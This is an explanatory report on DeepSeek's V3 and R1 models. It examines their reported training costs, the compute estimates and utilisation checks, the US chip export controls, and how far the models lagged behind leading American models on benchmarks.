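# DeepSeek's low-cost models and whether better algorithms can make up for less compute

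## The DeepSeek releases and the claim they were taken to prove

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and both scored close to the best American models on standard tests. It also reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million and used AI chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. Many people concluded that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they are right, AI companies may be overspending on data centres, and the United States cannot do much to slow Chinese AI by restricting chips.

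### A hedge fund's research company

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, graduated from Zhejiang University and in 2015 co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to predict market movements (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*). High-Flyer was buying GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI training, years before it had a language model to train, and by 2021 it was building a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Liang told the journalist Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that trading would have needed only a few cards and that the company bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new language-model company DeepSeek and gave it the goal of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence.

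For three years, DeepSeek's money came mainly from High-Flyer. It closed its first outside funding round, of more than $7 billion, in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). A second round has since valued it at about $92 billion (Yicai Global, 2026, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*). DeepSeek was therefore a much smaller company when it built V3 and R1, but in July 2024 Liang told the Chinese business publication Waves that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (annotated English translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*).

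### V2, V3 and R1

DeepSeek first drew wide attention in May 2024, with V2. Most Chinese companies at the time built on the design of Llama, the model family that Meta gives away, but DeepSeek changed the design. V2 needed far less memory because it used a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the ones before it. It also used a mixture of experts, a design in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Both changes made the model cheap to run. Waves put the cost at one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response, which surprised Liang, who said DeepSeek had simply worked out its costs and added a small margin.

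In the summer of 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, gave a reason for redesigning the model that was an early version of the claim V3 and R1 later made famous. He wanted to build stronger models with limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese work needed about four times as much computing power as the best work abroad. Weaker model designs and training methods accounted for one doubling, and learning less from the same data accounted for the other. He thought that Chinese companies were behind in algorithms as well as in chips, and he described DeepSeek's work as an attempt to close the gap.

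DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, according to the release list on its website (DeepSeek, 2026). The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3's performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that training took 2.788 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip used for one hour) on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The $5.6 million figure is the cost of renting the chips for those hours at an assumed $2 per GPU hour, and DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments.

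Engineers noticed V3's low training cost at once. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model, at least by the standard of 2024, for under $6 million. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who compared V3's 2.8 million GPU hours with the 30.8 million Meta had used for the largest Llama 3 model. V3 looked like the stronger model, with about an eleventh of the compute. Karpathy added that if V3 held up in further testing, it would be a very impressive piece of research and engineering "under resource constraints".

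R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and DeepSeek made it by training the V3 base model further. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's reasoning model, and released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell it. The price drew as much notice as the performance. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. But price is poor evidence about compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's large profit margins and DeepSeek's thin ones.

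The stock market reacted a week later. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of the company's value. This was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history and more than twice the previous record of about $279 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. The selling spread to companies that had expected to profit from data centre construction. Constellation Energy, an electricity producer, was down 20% when Ma wrote that day. Investors presumably reasoned that if a laboratory can reach the frontier with a fraction of the usual compute, the industry will need fewer chips and less power. Yet the training figures had been public since December. The fall reflects how widely investors came to believe the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

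### What training compute is

In this debate, "compute" means either the arithmetic done to train or run a model or the hardware capacity to do it. The arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens a little more probable. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model produces its own answers to problems instead of imitating text. A scoring rule grades the answers, and training shifts the parameters towards those that scored well. For R1, DeepSeek began with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or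 code that must pass a set of tests, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Epoch AI observed that public discussion of R1 often conflated the two stages. The $5.6 million figure covers V3 but not the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1, which Epoch AI estimated took much less compute than the pre-training.

Researchers expect more compute to give a better model because of an empirical regularity called a scaling law. They train a series of models of increasing size on increasing amounts of text, measure each one's loss (how badly it predicts unseen text), and fit a curve to the results. The loss falls smoothly as a power of the compute. In the version that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Small reductions in loss have brought large gains in what models can do, and laboratories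 have multiplied their compute by ten several times over. In Liang's view, OpenAI's GPT-3 made it clear in 2020 that progress would need a lot of compute.

A scaling law describes one way of building and training models. With a better design or better data, models follow a different curve and reach the same loss with less compute. Everyone in the debate agrees that better algorithms make up for fewer chips in this way, but they disagree about how much of this improvement DeepSeek achieved and whether it is enough to cancel a rival's advantage in hardware.

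Pre-training compute is easy to estimate from two published numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. When a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training must then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about 4 more. For V3 the sum is

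6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is usually written 3.3e24. Epoch AI did the same calculation and rounded it to 3e24. Only the active parameters count, and that matters a great deal for a mixture of experts: if every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, the same text would have taken about eighteen times as much arithmetic.

The estimate is approximate, since it ignores some of the work done in the attention mechanism, and it covers only one run. It counts FLOPs, while the other two figures in circulation are in GPU hours and dollars. GPU hours also depend on how fast the chips are and how much of that speed the engineers use, so a company could halve its GPU hours through better engineering without reducing its FLOPs. The dollar figure depends on these things and on the price of renting the chips.

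### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced the rules in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau aimed to limit China's ability to buy high-end chips with military uses and to make its own.

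Under the 2022 rule, a chip like Nvidia's needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and the other for the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. Regulators cared about the links between chips because training a large model is split across thousands of them, which must constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, reached both thresholds. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made a version of the H100 called the H800, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. It fell below the second threshold, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

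The gap stayed open for a year, until October 2023, when the bureau dropped the link-speed test and began judging chips on their arithmetic performance and their performance per unit of silicon area. The change ended legal sales of the H800 to China but did not apply to chips that Chinese companies already had. A company that bought H800s before the change could lawfully train on them in 2024, and DeepSeek reported using H800s for V3.

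Some researchers already thought this approach was failing. A month before V3 appeared, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that better software could defeat any control based on hardware thresholds. It gave the example of Tencent, another Chinese company, which had trained a strong mixture-of-experts model on the H20, a slower Nvidia chip that complied with the rules. It also argued that the original threshold for links between chips was set with too little regard for what companies could train on chips just below it.

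### The argument

The story most people heard in early 2025 ran as it does in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*: the export controls left DeepSeek without the chips it needed to compete, so it had to find more efficient ways to train. Put together with Willison's remark about the price of a frontier model and Karpathy's comparison with Llama, the reasoning comes to this:

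1. DeepSeek's models matched the frontier, the best models of the time.
2. DeepSeek used far less compute than the makers of those models.
3. The saving came from DeepSeek's own algorithms.
4. Export controls had left DeepSeek short of compute.

Therefore, ingenuity can offset a compute disadvantage.

The argument depends on each premise. If V3 and R1 trailed the frontier, then DeepSeek made up only part of its disadvantage, and it matters how much was left. If the compute was not much lower, there is no saving to explain. If the saving came from other companies' models, it would show that a follower can borrow from others rather than that it can make do with less compute. And if DeepSeek had plenty of chips, its results tell us little about what a company without them could achieve, however efficient DeepSeek is.

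The meaning of "compute" also shifts between the second and fourth premises. The second, as people usually defended it, is about the arithmetic in one training run, while the fourth is about the hardware a company has for everything it does, including failed experiments and answering users' questions. A laboratory can do one low-cost run on a small part of a large stock of chips, so neither claim is evidence for the other.

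A clean test would start from equal performance at the same date, measured by outsiders on tests that the developer did not select. The date matters because methods improve across the field, so a model that equals last year's best should cost less to train than last year's best did, whoever trains it.

The test would also need the total compute used on both sides, including the experiments behind each final run. DeepSeek published unusually full figures for V3, but the test needs the same figures for its rivals. Karpathy's comparison used Llama, whose maker publishes these figures, but Llama was not the model DeepSeek claimed to equal.

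Independence of method is harder to define, because every laboratory builds on published research and no one would count that against DeepSeek. The line has to fall somewhere between reading a rival's papers and training on a rival's outputs. The last requirement is that the controls left DeepSeek with substantially less hardware than it would otherwise have had, and less than its competitors had, while it was developing V3 and R1. Liang was in a position to know when he complained about chip bans, but he gave no quantities, and the test can't be applied without them.

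## What the reported training costs include

The $5.6 million figure for V3 covers one training run, but many people read it as the cost of developing the model. They compared it with much larger figures for other things, such as the price of all the chips DeepSeek could use or the budget of an American laboratory. A cost comparison can support the claim that DeepSeek used far less compute only if both figures cover the same kind of cost.

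### The cost table for V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the total into three stages. Pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU hours, about 96% of the total. Context extension, which trained the model to handle texts of up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000, took another 119,000. Post-training, which turned a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions, took only 5,000. Together the stages took 2,788,000 GPU hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 per GPU hour.

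DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU hours to pre-train on each trillion tokens, which is 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. For 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives the pre-training figure of 2,664,000 GPU hours, or about 54 days.

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it didn't actually pay the assumed $2 an hour. Rent is still a reasonable measure, because a rental company has to recover the cost of its chips, electricity and buildings from the hours it rents out. Epoch AI also puts the 2024 market rate for an H100 at about $2 an hour, with a plausible range of $1.50 to $3. Within that range the V3 run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, so the choice of price matters little when the rival figures are in the tens or hundreds of millions.

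The costs that DeepSeek's total leaves out matter more than those it includes. The total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a model and train it again to see what difference the part makes.

One of these experiments tested training with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. Before training V3 largely this way, DeepSeek tried the method on two smaller models, training them on about a trillion tokens and comparing the results with 16-bit training. The larger model was about the size of V2. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that V2 takes 155 billion FLOP to train on each token. If DeepSeek trained both the 8-bit and the 16-bit version of the larger model on the full trillion tokens, this comparison took about 3.1e23 FLOP, nearly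 a tenth of the compute for V3's pre-training. DeepSeek tried to limit the compute used for such work by testing each technique on small models, tuning it briefly at large scale and then combining everything in one full run.

In post-training, DeepSeek trained V3 on reasoning examples from an internal model in the R1 series, and the table has no entry for producing that model.

### Four meanings of cost

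In early 2025 debates, the "cost" of DeepSeek's models could mean any of four things. The narrowest was the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. A broader meaning covered all the compute used for research and development, including trial runs, abandoned runs and the generation of training data. Some people meant the purchase price of the chips and servers the company owned, whatever it used them for. Others meant the whole company's spending, including salaries, electricity and the computing needed to answer users.

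The $5.576 million reported for V3 excludes research and experiments. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for that reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The criticism is fair when applied to the headlines, but not to DeepSeek, which had listed the omissions itself.

The largest numbers in the dispute came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost a further $944 million. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. Some press reports gave a different figure for the servers, such as the $1.3 billion reported by Deccan Herald. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used SemiAnalysis's chip count to estimate that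 the chips cost around $1 billion.

| Meaning of cost | What it counts | Figures for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Chip time for the run that produced the released model | $5.576 million for V3; a further $294,000 for R1 |
| All research and development compute | Final runs, experiments, failed runs, data generation | DeepSeek has published no figure |
| Hardware owned | Purchase price of chips and servers | About $1.6 billion for servers (Patel and colleagues); about $1 billion for chips (Amodei) |
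| Whole company | All spending, including staff, power and service to users | $944 million for operating the servers, which is only part of it (Patel and colleagues) |

Tom's Hardware reported the $1.6 billion as undermining the idea that DeepSeek reinvented AI training with dramatically lower investment. The figure does undermine the idea that DeepSeek was a tiny company with almost no hardware, but it doesn't contradict the $5.6 million. Patel and colleagues compared the $5.6 million to the price of one item in a product's bill of materials, which can be correct even if the whole product is very expensive.

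A rough calculation shows that the two are consistent. It assumes that the servers hold the roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek could use, that they last four years, and that the $944 million covers operating them for that time. Each chip then costs about $51,000 over its life, or $1.45 an hour. V3's training run used about 4% of the chips for eight weeks, a total of 2.788 million GPU hours. At that rate the run would cost about $4 million, which is less than DeepSeek's own figure.

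DeepSeek could use the rest of the hardware for experiments, other models and serving users. But it shared its chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading, so not all of them were available for AI research. The $1.6 billion is therefore relevant to whether DeepSeek was short of compute at all, but it isn't an estimate of what the company spent on research, let alone of what V3 cost.

### Checking the GPU hours

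DeepSeek reported the GPU hours itself, and some people suspected that it had understated them. Outsiders can check the figure by estimating utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that training achieves. If DeepSeek had hidden most of its GPU hours, the reported hours would imply an implausibly high utilisation.

The standard estimate of V3's pre-training compute is 3.3e24 FLOP. Divided by the reported time, it gives the average speed of each chip:

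3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

Epoch AI compared this with a peak of 1.5e15 FLOP per second for 8-bit arithmetic and got a utilisation of about 23%. That peak is for the PCIe version of the H800, a card that plugs into an ordinary server. Epoch AI explicitly assumed that DeepSeek used this version, but the company used the SXM version, a faster module. The V3 report suggests this by describing servers that connect eight chips through NVLink, Nvidia's fast links, and NVSwitch, the switch that joins those links. Zhao and colleagues confirm it.

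The SXM version peaks at 9.89e14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and at twice that, about 1.98e15, in 8-bit. Measured against the 8-bit peak, V3's utilisation falls to about 17%.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report a utilisation of about 39% for the same training set-up, more than twice the figure above, but only because they measured it differently. They divide by the GPU's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is half its 8-bit peak. They also count the arithmetic in the attention mechanism, which the standard estimate leaves out, and this raises V3's compute from 222 billion to about 250 billion FLOP per token. With both changes, the reported GPU hours also give 39%. Neither peak is quite right for V3, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit but kept some operations, including attention, at higher precision.

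The utilisation is unremarkable by any of these measures. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% when they estimate the cost of pre-training on H800s, and they use the 8-bit peak for models trained in 8-bit. V3's 17% is near the bottom of that range. Epoch AI thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for such a model, and found it puzzling that the run did not cost less.

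Zhao and colleagues also measured the training speed at 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million GPU hours, almost exactly the figure in the cost table. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so the match shows that its account is consistent but does not independently verify it.

An outsider's calculation also agrees, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it contains two errors that partly cancel. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, applied general formulas to V3's published dimensions, predicted 2.9e24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours, and called the agreement remarkably good. But he counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation instead of the usual two, which made his total too low. He also assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages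 of 32,000 tokens, a length it reached only in the context extension, and this made his total too high.

None of these checks can establish how much text DeepSeek used. As Amodei pointed out, anyone can verify the size of the model but not the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text for twice as long, the utilisation would be the same and the true cost would be about $11 million. A much larger understatement is unlikely, because a $100 million run would have required about 265 trillion tokens, and Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion.

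### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek did not disclose how much compute it used to train R1 when it released the model in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate. They believed that reinforcement learning at this scale needed so much compute that disclosing the figure would have revealed more GPUs than DeepSeek's account suggested. Amodei, by contrast, guessed that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap.

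Epoch AI estimated the cost of R1's reinforcement learning. R1's paper showed about 8,000 training steps and answers that averaged about 4,000 tokens. Epoch AI assumed that each step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers to each, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, which makes about 2 trillion generated tokens in total. It counted 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, half for generating the token and half for learning from it. The total came to 6.1e23 FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips worked as efficiently as in pre-training.

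That covered only the first round of reinforcement learning. A second round of the same size would have doubled the cost. But Epoch AI thought it might well have assumed too many answers, so it kept $1 million as its estimate for the whole process of turning V3 into R1.

DeepSeek gave its own figure in September 2025, in the supplement to the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It had trained two models on 512 H800s. R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples, took about 198 hours. R1 itself took about 80. DeepSeek also spent 5,000 GPU hours creating example answers for R1 to learn from. The sum is easy to rebuild:

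- R1-Zero: 512 chips × 198 hours ≈ 101,000 GPU hours
- Example answers: 5,000 GPU hours
- R1: 512 chips × 80 hours ≈ 41,000 GPU hours
- Total: 147,000 GPU hours × $2 = $294,000

Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about three and a half times too high, which is close given how little information it had, though this may be partly luck. For a smaller model trained by the same kind of reinforcement learning, the supplement lists 32 questions per step with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per step. Epoch AI had assumed more than 65,000. If the settings for R1-Zero were similar, the training needed far less arithmetic than Epoch AI thought, and the chips must have worked far less efficiently than in pre-training. Low efficiency is normal in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time generating long answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity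 idle. Denain and Wu also assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

The $294,000 is a final-run cost like V3's, with similar exclusions. The table omits DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips. The total also excludes the base model. R1-Zero and R1 both start from the version of V3 before post-training, which had already taken 2,783,000 GPU hours to train. Training R1 from scratch would take about 2.93 million GPU hours and cost about $5.9 million, and the reasoning stage accounts for only 5% of that.

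In January, people had mistaken V3's $5.6 million for the cost of R1. In September, some reporters made the opposite mistake and treated R1's extra cost as the whole cost, which made the total look about a twentieth of what it was. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* gave the figures as $294,000 and 512 chips. A Reuters report carried by CTV News compared the $294,000 with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training a foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million. A foundation model is the product of pre-training, so Altman's figure should be compared with V3's cost, which the report did not mention. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* has $300,000 in its subheading, though its text explains that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model.

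### Comparing like with like

Altman's $100 million is a poor benchmark even for V3, because he was talking about GPT-4, an older model, and didn't explain what the figure included. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that renting 30,000 GPUs at $3 an hour for 50 days would cost $108 million, so he may have meant only the final run. He may equally have meant several runs and the experiments before them.

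Amodei's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more useful, because the V3 report describes V3 as comparable to that model. He wrote that it cost "a few $10M's" to train and that the training did not involve any larger or more expensive model. He distinguished this from Anthropic's spending on research, so he seems to have meant the same kind of cost as DeepSeek's table. V3 cost less than a fifth as much if the true number was $30 million, and about a ninth as much if it was $50 million.

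Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had an interest in making DeepSeek's advantage look small. Still, he accepted that V3 had cost a good deal less. He objected to people comparing $6 million with billions. He also said Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. He thought Sonnet was still the better model. Some of the difference in cost therefore comes from DeepSeek having an easier target and starting later.

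OpenAI has published no training figures for GPT-4o, the other model that DeepSeek named. Epoch AI put GPT-4o's training compute between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP, which is 3 to 15 times V3's. This range overlaps with the one for Sonnet. Based on the two ranges, V3's final run seems to have cost between a third and a fifteenth as much as those of its American counterparts, and probably nearer the middle. That is a large saving, but far smaller than the hundredfold or thousandfold savings in some accounts.

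American laboratories were also doing much larger runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. Even at the low end of both ranges, and at a rent of $1.50 per GPU per hour, the run would have cost about $130 million, 23 times as much as V3's. The ratio shows how much more a leading laboratory could spend on one run, but it doesn't measure DeepSeek's efficiency, because GPT-4.5 was a bigger model than V3 and OpenAI did not build it to be cheap.

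Figures for research compute are much scarcer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years.

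Denain and Wu later found that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than final runs. Both companies had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai spent $216 million in total on research and development compute and MiniMax spent $141 million, both small fractions of OpenAI's budget.

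If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the compute behind V3 and R1, including experiments, cost roughly $26 million to $61 million. This estimate is extrapolated from only three companies, but it is probably closer than $5.6 million to what a company would have to spend to develop such models. The high end is about eleven times the headline figure but far below OpenAI's $5 billion, which paid for many more models.

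Including the cost of experiments for both DeepSeek and its rivals changes the ratio between their costs only if one side needed proportionally more experiments. Rivals at the frontier may have needed more, because they had to find out which ideas work, while a follower can read the published research, study the leaders' models or train on their outputs. A follower should therefore use a larger share of its compute for final runs. Denain and Wu found that this was true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai. Even MiniMax's share is uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated training compute went into one video model, which they estimated cost between $5 million and $51 million. If followers do save on experiments, DeepSeek's total costs were low partly because other companies had already paid to find out what works.

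Amodei argued that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories, but OpenAI spent far more. SemiAnalysis's estimates for servers and operating costs, spread over four years, come to about $640 million a year, including whatever High-Flyer used for trading. OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024 alone, including the cost of serving its users. Amodei's description may fit his own company, Anthropic, better, since Epoch AI judged that it was well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. Spending has grown quickly since then, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

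## How far behind the leading models DeepSeek was

V3's low training cost is evidence of efficiency only if V3 was as good as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since a weaker model should cost less to train.

### V3 and R1 on DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek compared V3 with both models on 22 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In the results table of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 beats GPT-4o on 20 of the 22 and Sonnet on 16. Some of the leads are trivial, such as 0.2 points over Sonnet on MMLU. A selection of the scores gives a better idea of V3's strengths and weaknesses:

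| Benchmark | Task | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (percentile among competitors) | 51.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
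| SimpleQA | Short factual questions in English | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |

V3's biggest leads were in competition mathematics and programming contests. Some of this advantage probably comes from the internal reasoning model whose solutions DeepSeek used in V3's post-training, rather than from the cheap pre-training run. Sonnet was better at graduate-level science and much better at fixing real software, which fits Amodei's comment that Sonnet remained well ahead in real-world coding. V3 was the weakest of the three at recalling facts in English, but the strongest in Chinese.

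DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was seven months old when V3 came out. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, in September 2024. V3 beat o1-preview on one set of mathematics problems, but DeepSeek claimed the best mathematics scores overall only among models that don't write out long chains of reasoning. V3 had caught up with the best conventional models while the frontier was moving to reasoning models.

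R1 was also a reasoning model, and DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, with o1 leading on six. Epoch AI considered this about as close as anyone could expect, but thought o1 was probably still the better model because companies tend to publish results that favour their own products. A neutral selection of benchmarks would probably have shown o1 doing a little better.

A developer can make its model look better than it is without reporting false scores, by choosing which benchmarks to publish and which versions of rival models to run. It can also train its model specifically for well-known public tests, and the questions may already be in the training text. Private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see, avoid most of these problems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 scores on 17 benchmarks, compared open models such as DeepSeek's,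 which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies offer only as a service. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

### From scores to months

A gap in scores is hard to interpret. V3 was six points below Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, which might represent two months of progress or a year's. A more useful measure is the model's lag, the number of months since a rival first reached the same level. Lag matters for the argument about compute because the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling, by a factor of about four each year on Amodei's guess.

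Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, based on when the models were trained. Measured by release dates, the lag was about six months, since Sonnet came out in June 2024.

*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that the Sonnet model that was so good at coding was a newer version. DeepSeek's table also used that version, which dates from October 2024. If the objection is right, Amodei combined the original Sonnet's age with the update's performance. V3 might then have been better than the original and worse than the update, which would mean it was between two and six months behind by release date. Amodei did not publish the scores that would settle this.

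Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the American laboratories in software efficiency, based on a comparison of the V3 base model with their models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a longer lag using the Intelligence Index, a combined score that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. For each leading open model, it identified the earliest closed model that equalled it. V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older, the widest gap in the series.

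R1 was released less than a month after V3 and was much closer to its rivals. It came out four months after o1-preview, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. On the tests DeepSeek published, R1 roughly matched the leading models, but V3, the model whose low cost caused the excitement, was probably about six months behind or more.

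Amodei thought R1 succeeded because of its timing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, all the companies were spending little on it, and a small increase in spending brought large gains. Several companies with strong base models could therefore make good reasoning models at about the same time. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose.

DeepSeek was behind again in US government tests published in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark. The gap was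 largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and the commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". The department had an interest in the outcome, but NIST's finding that DeepSeek was weakest at practical software work agrees with DeepSeek's own table for V3.

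### The compute behind the later models

By December 2025, DeepSeek no longer thought that better algorithms would let it stay close to the frontier with training runs the size of V3's. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on an updated model, the company wrote that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening. It blamed this partly on open-model developers using too little compute for post-training.

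V3.2 was developed from V3 with only a little more pre-training. The last round used about 0.95 trillion tokens, some 6% of the 14.8 trillion used for V3. DeepSeek concentrated on reinforcement learning instead, spending more than 10% of the pre-training cost on it, compared with about 5% for R1. On reasoning tasks V3.2 came close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. V3.2 scored 93.1 against GPT-5's 94.6 on the 2025 AIME, and 25.1 against 26.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Google's newer Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 95.0 and 37.7.

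DeepSeek said that V3.2 still knew less about the world than the leading models, needed longer answers to reach the same quality and was worse at complex tasks. It attributed the narrower knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" and planned to fix it with more pre-training compute. That explanation is DeepSeek's judgment rather than an experimental result, but the company was famous for using little compute and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its need for more.

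DeepSeek carried out the plan in V4, which it released in April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate of its pre-training compute is

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about three times V3's. Most of the increase came from using more than twice as much text.

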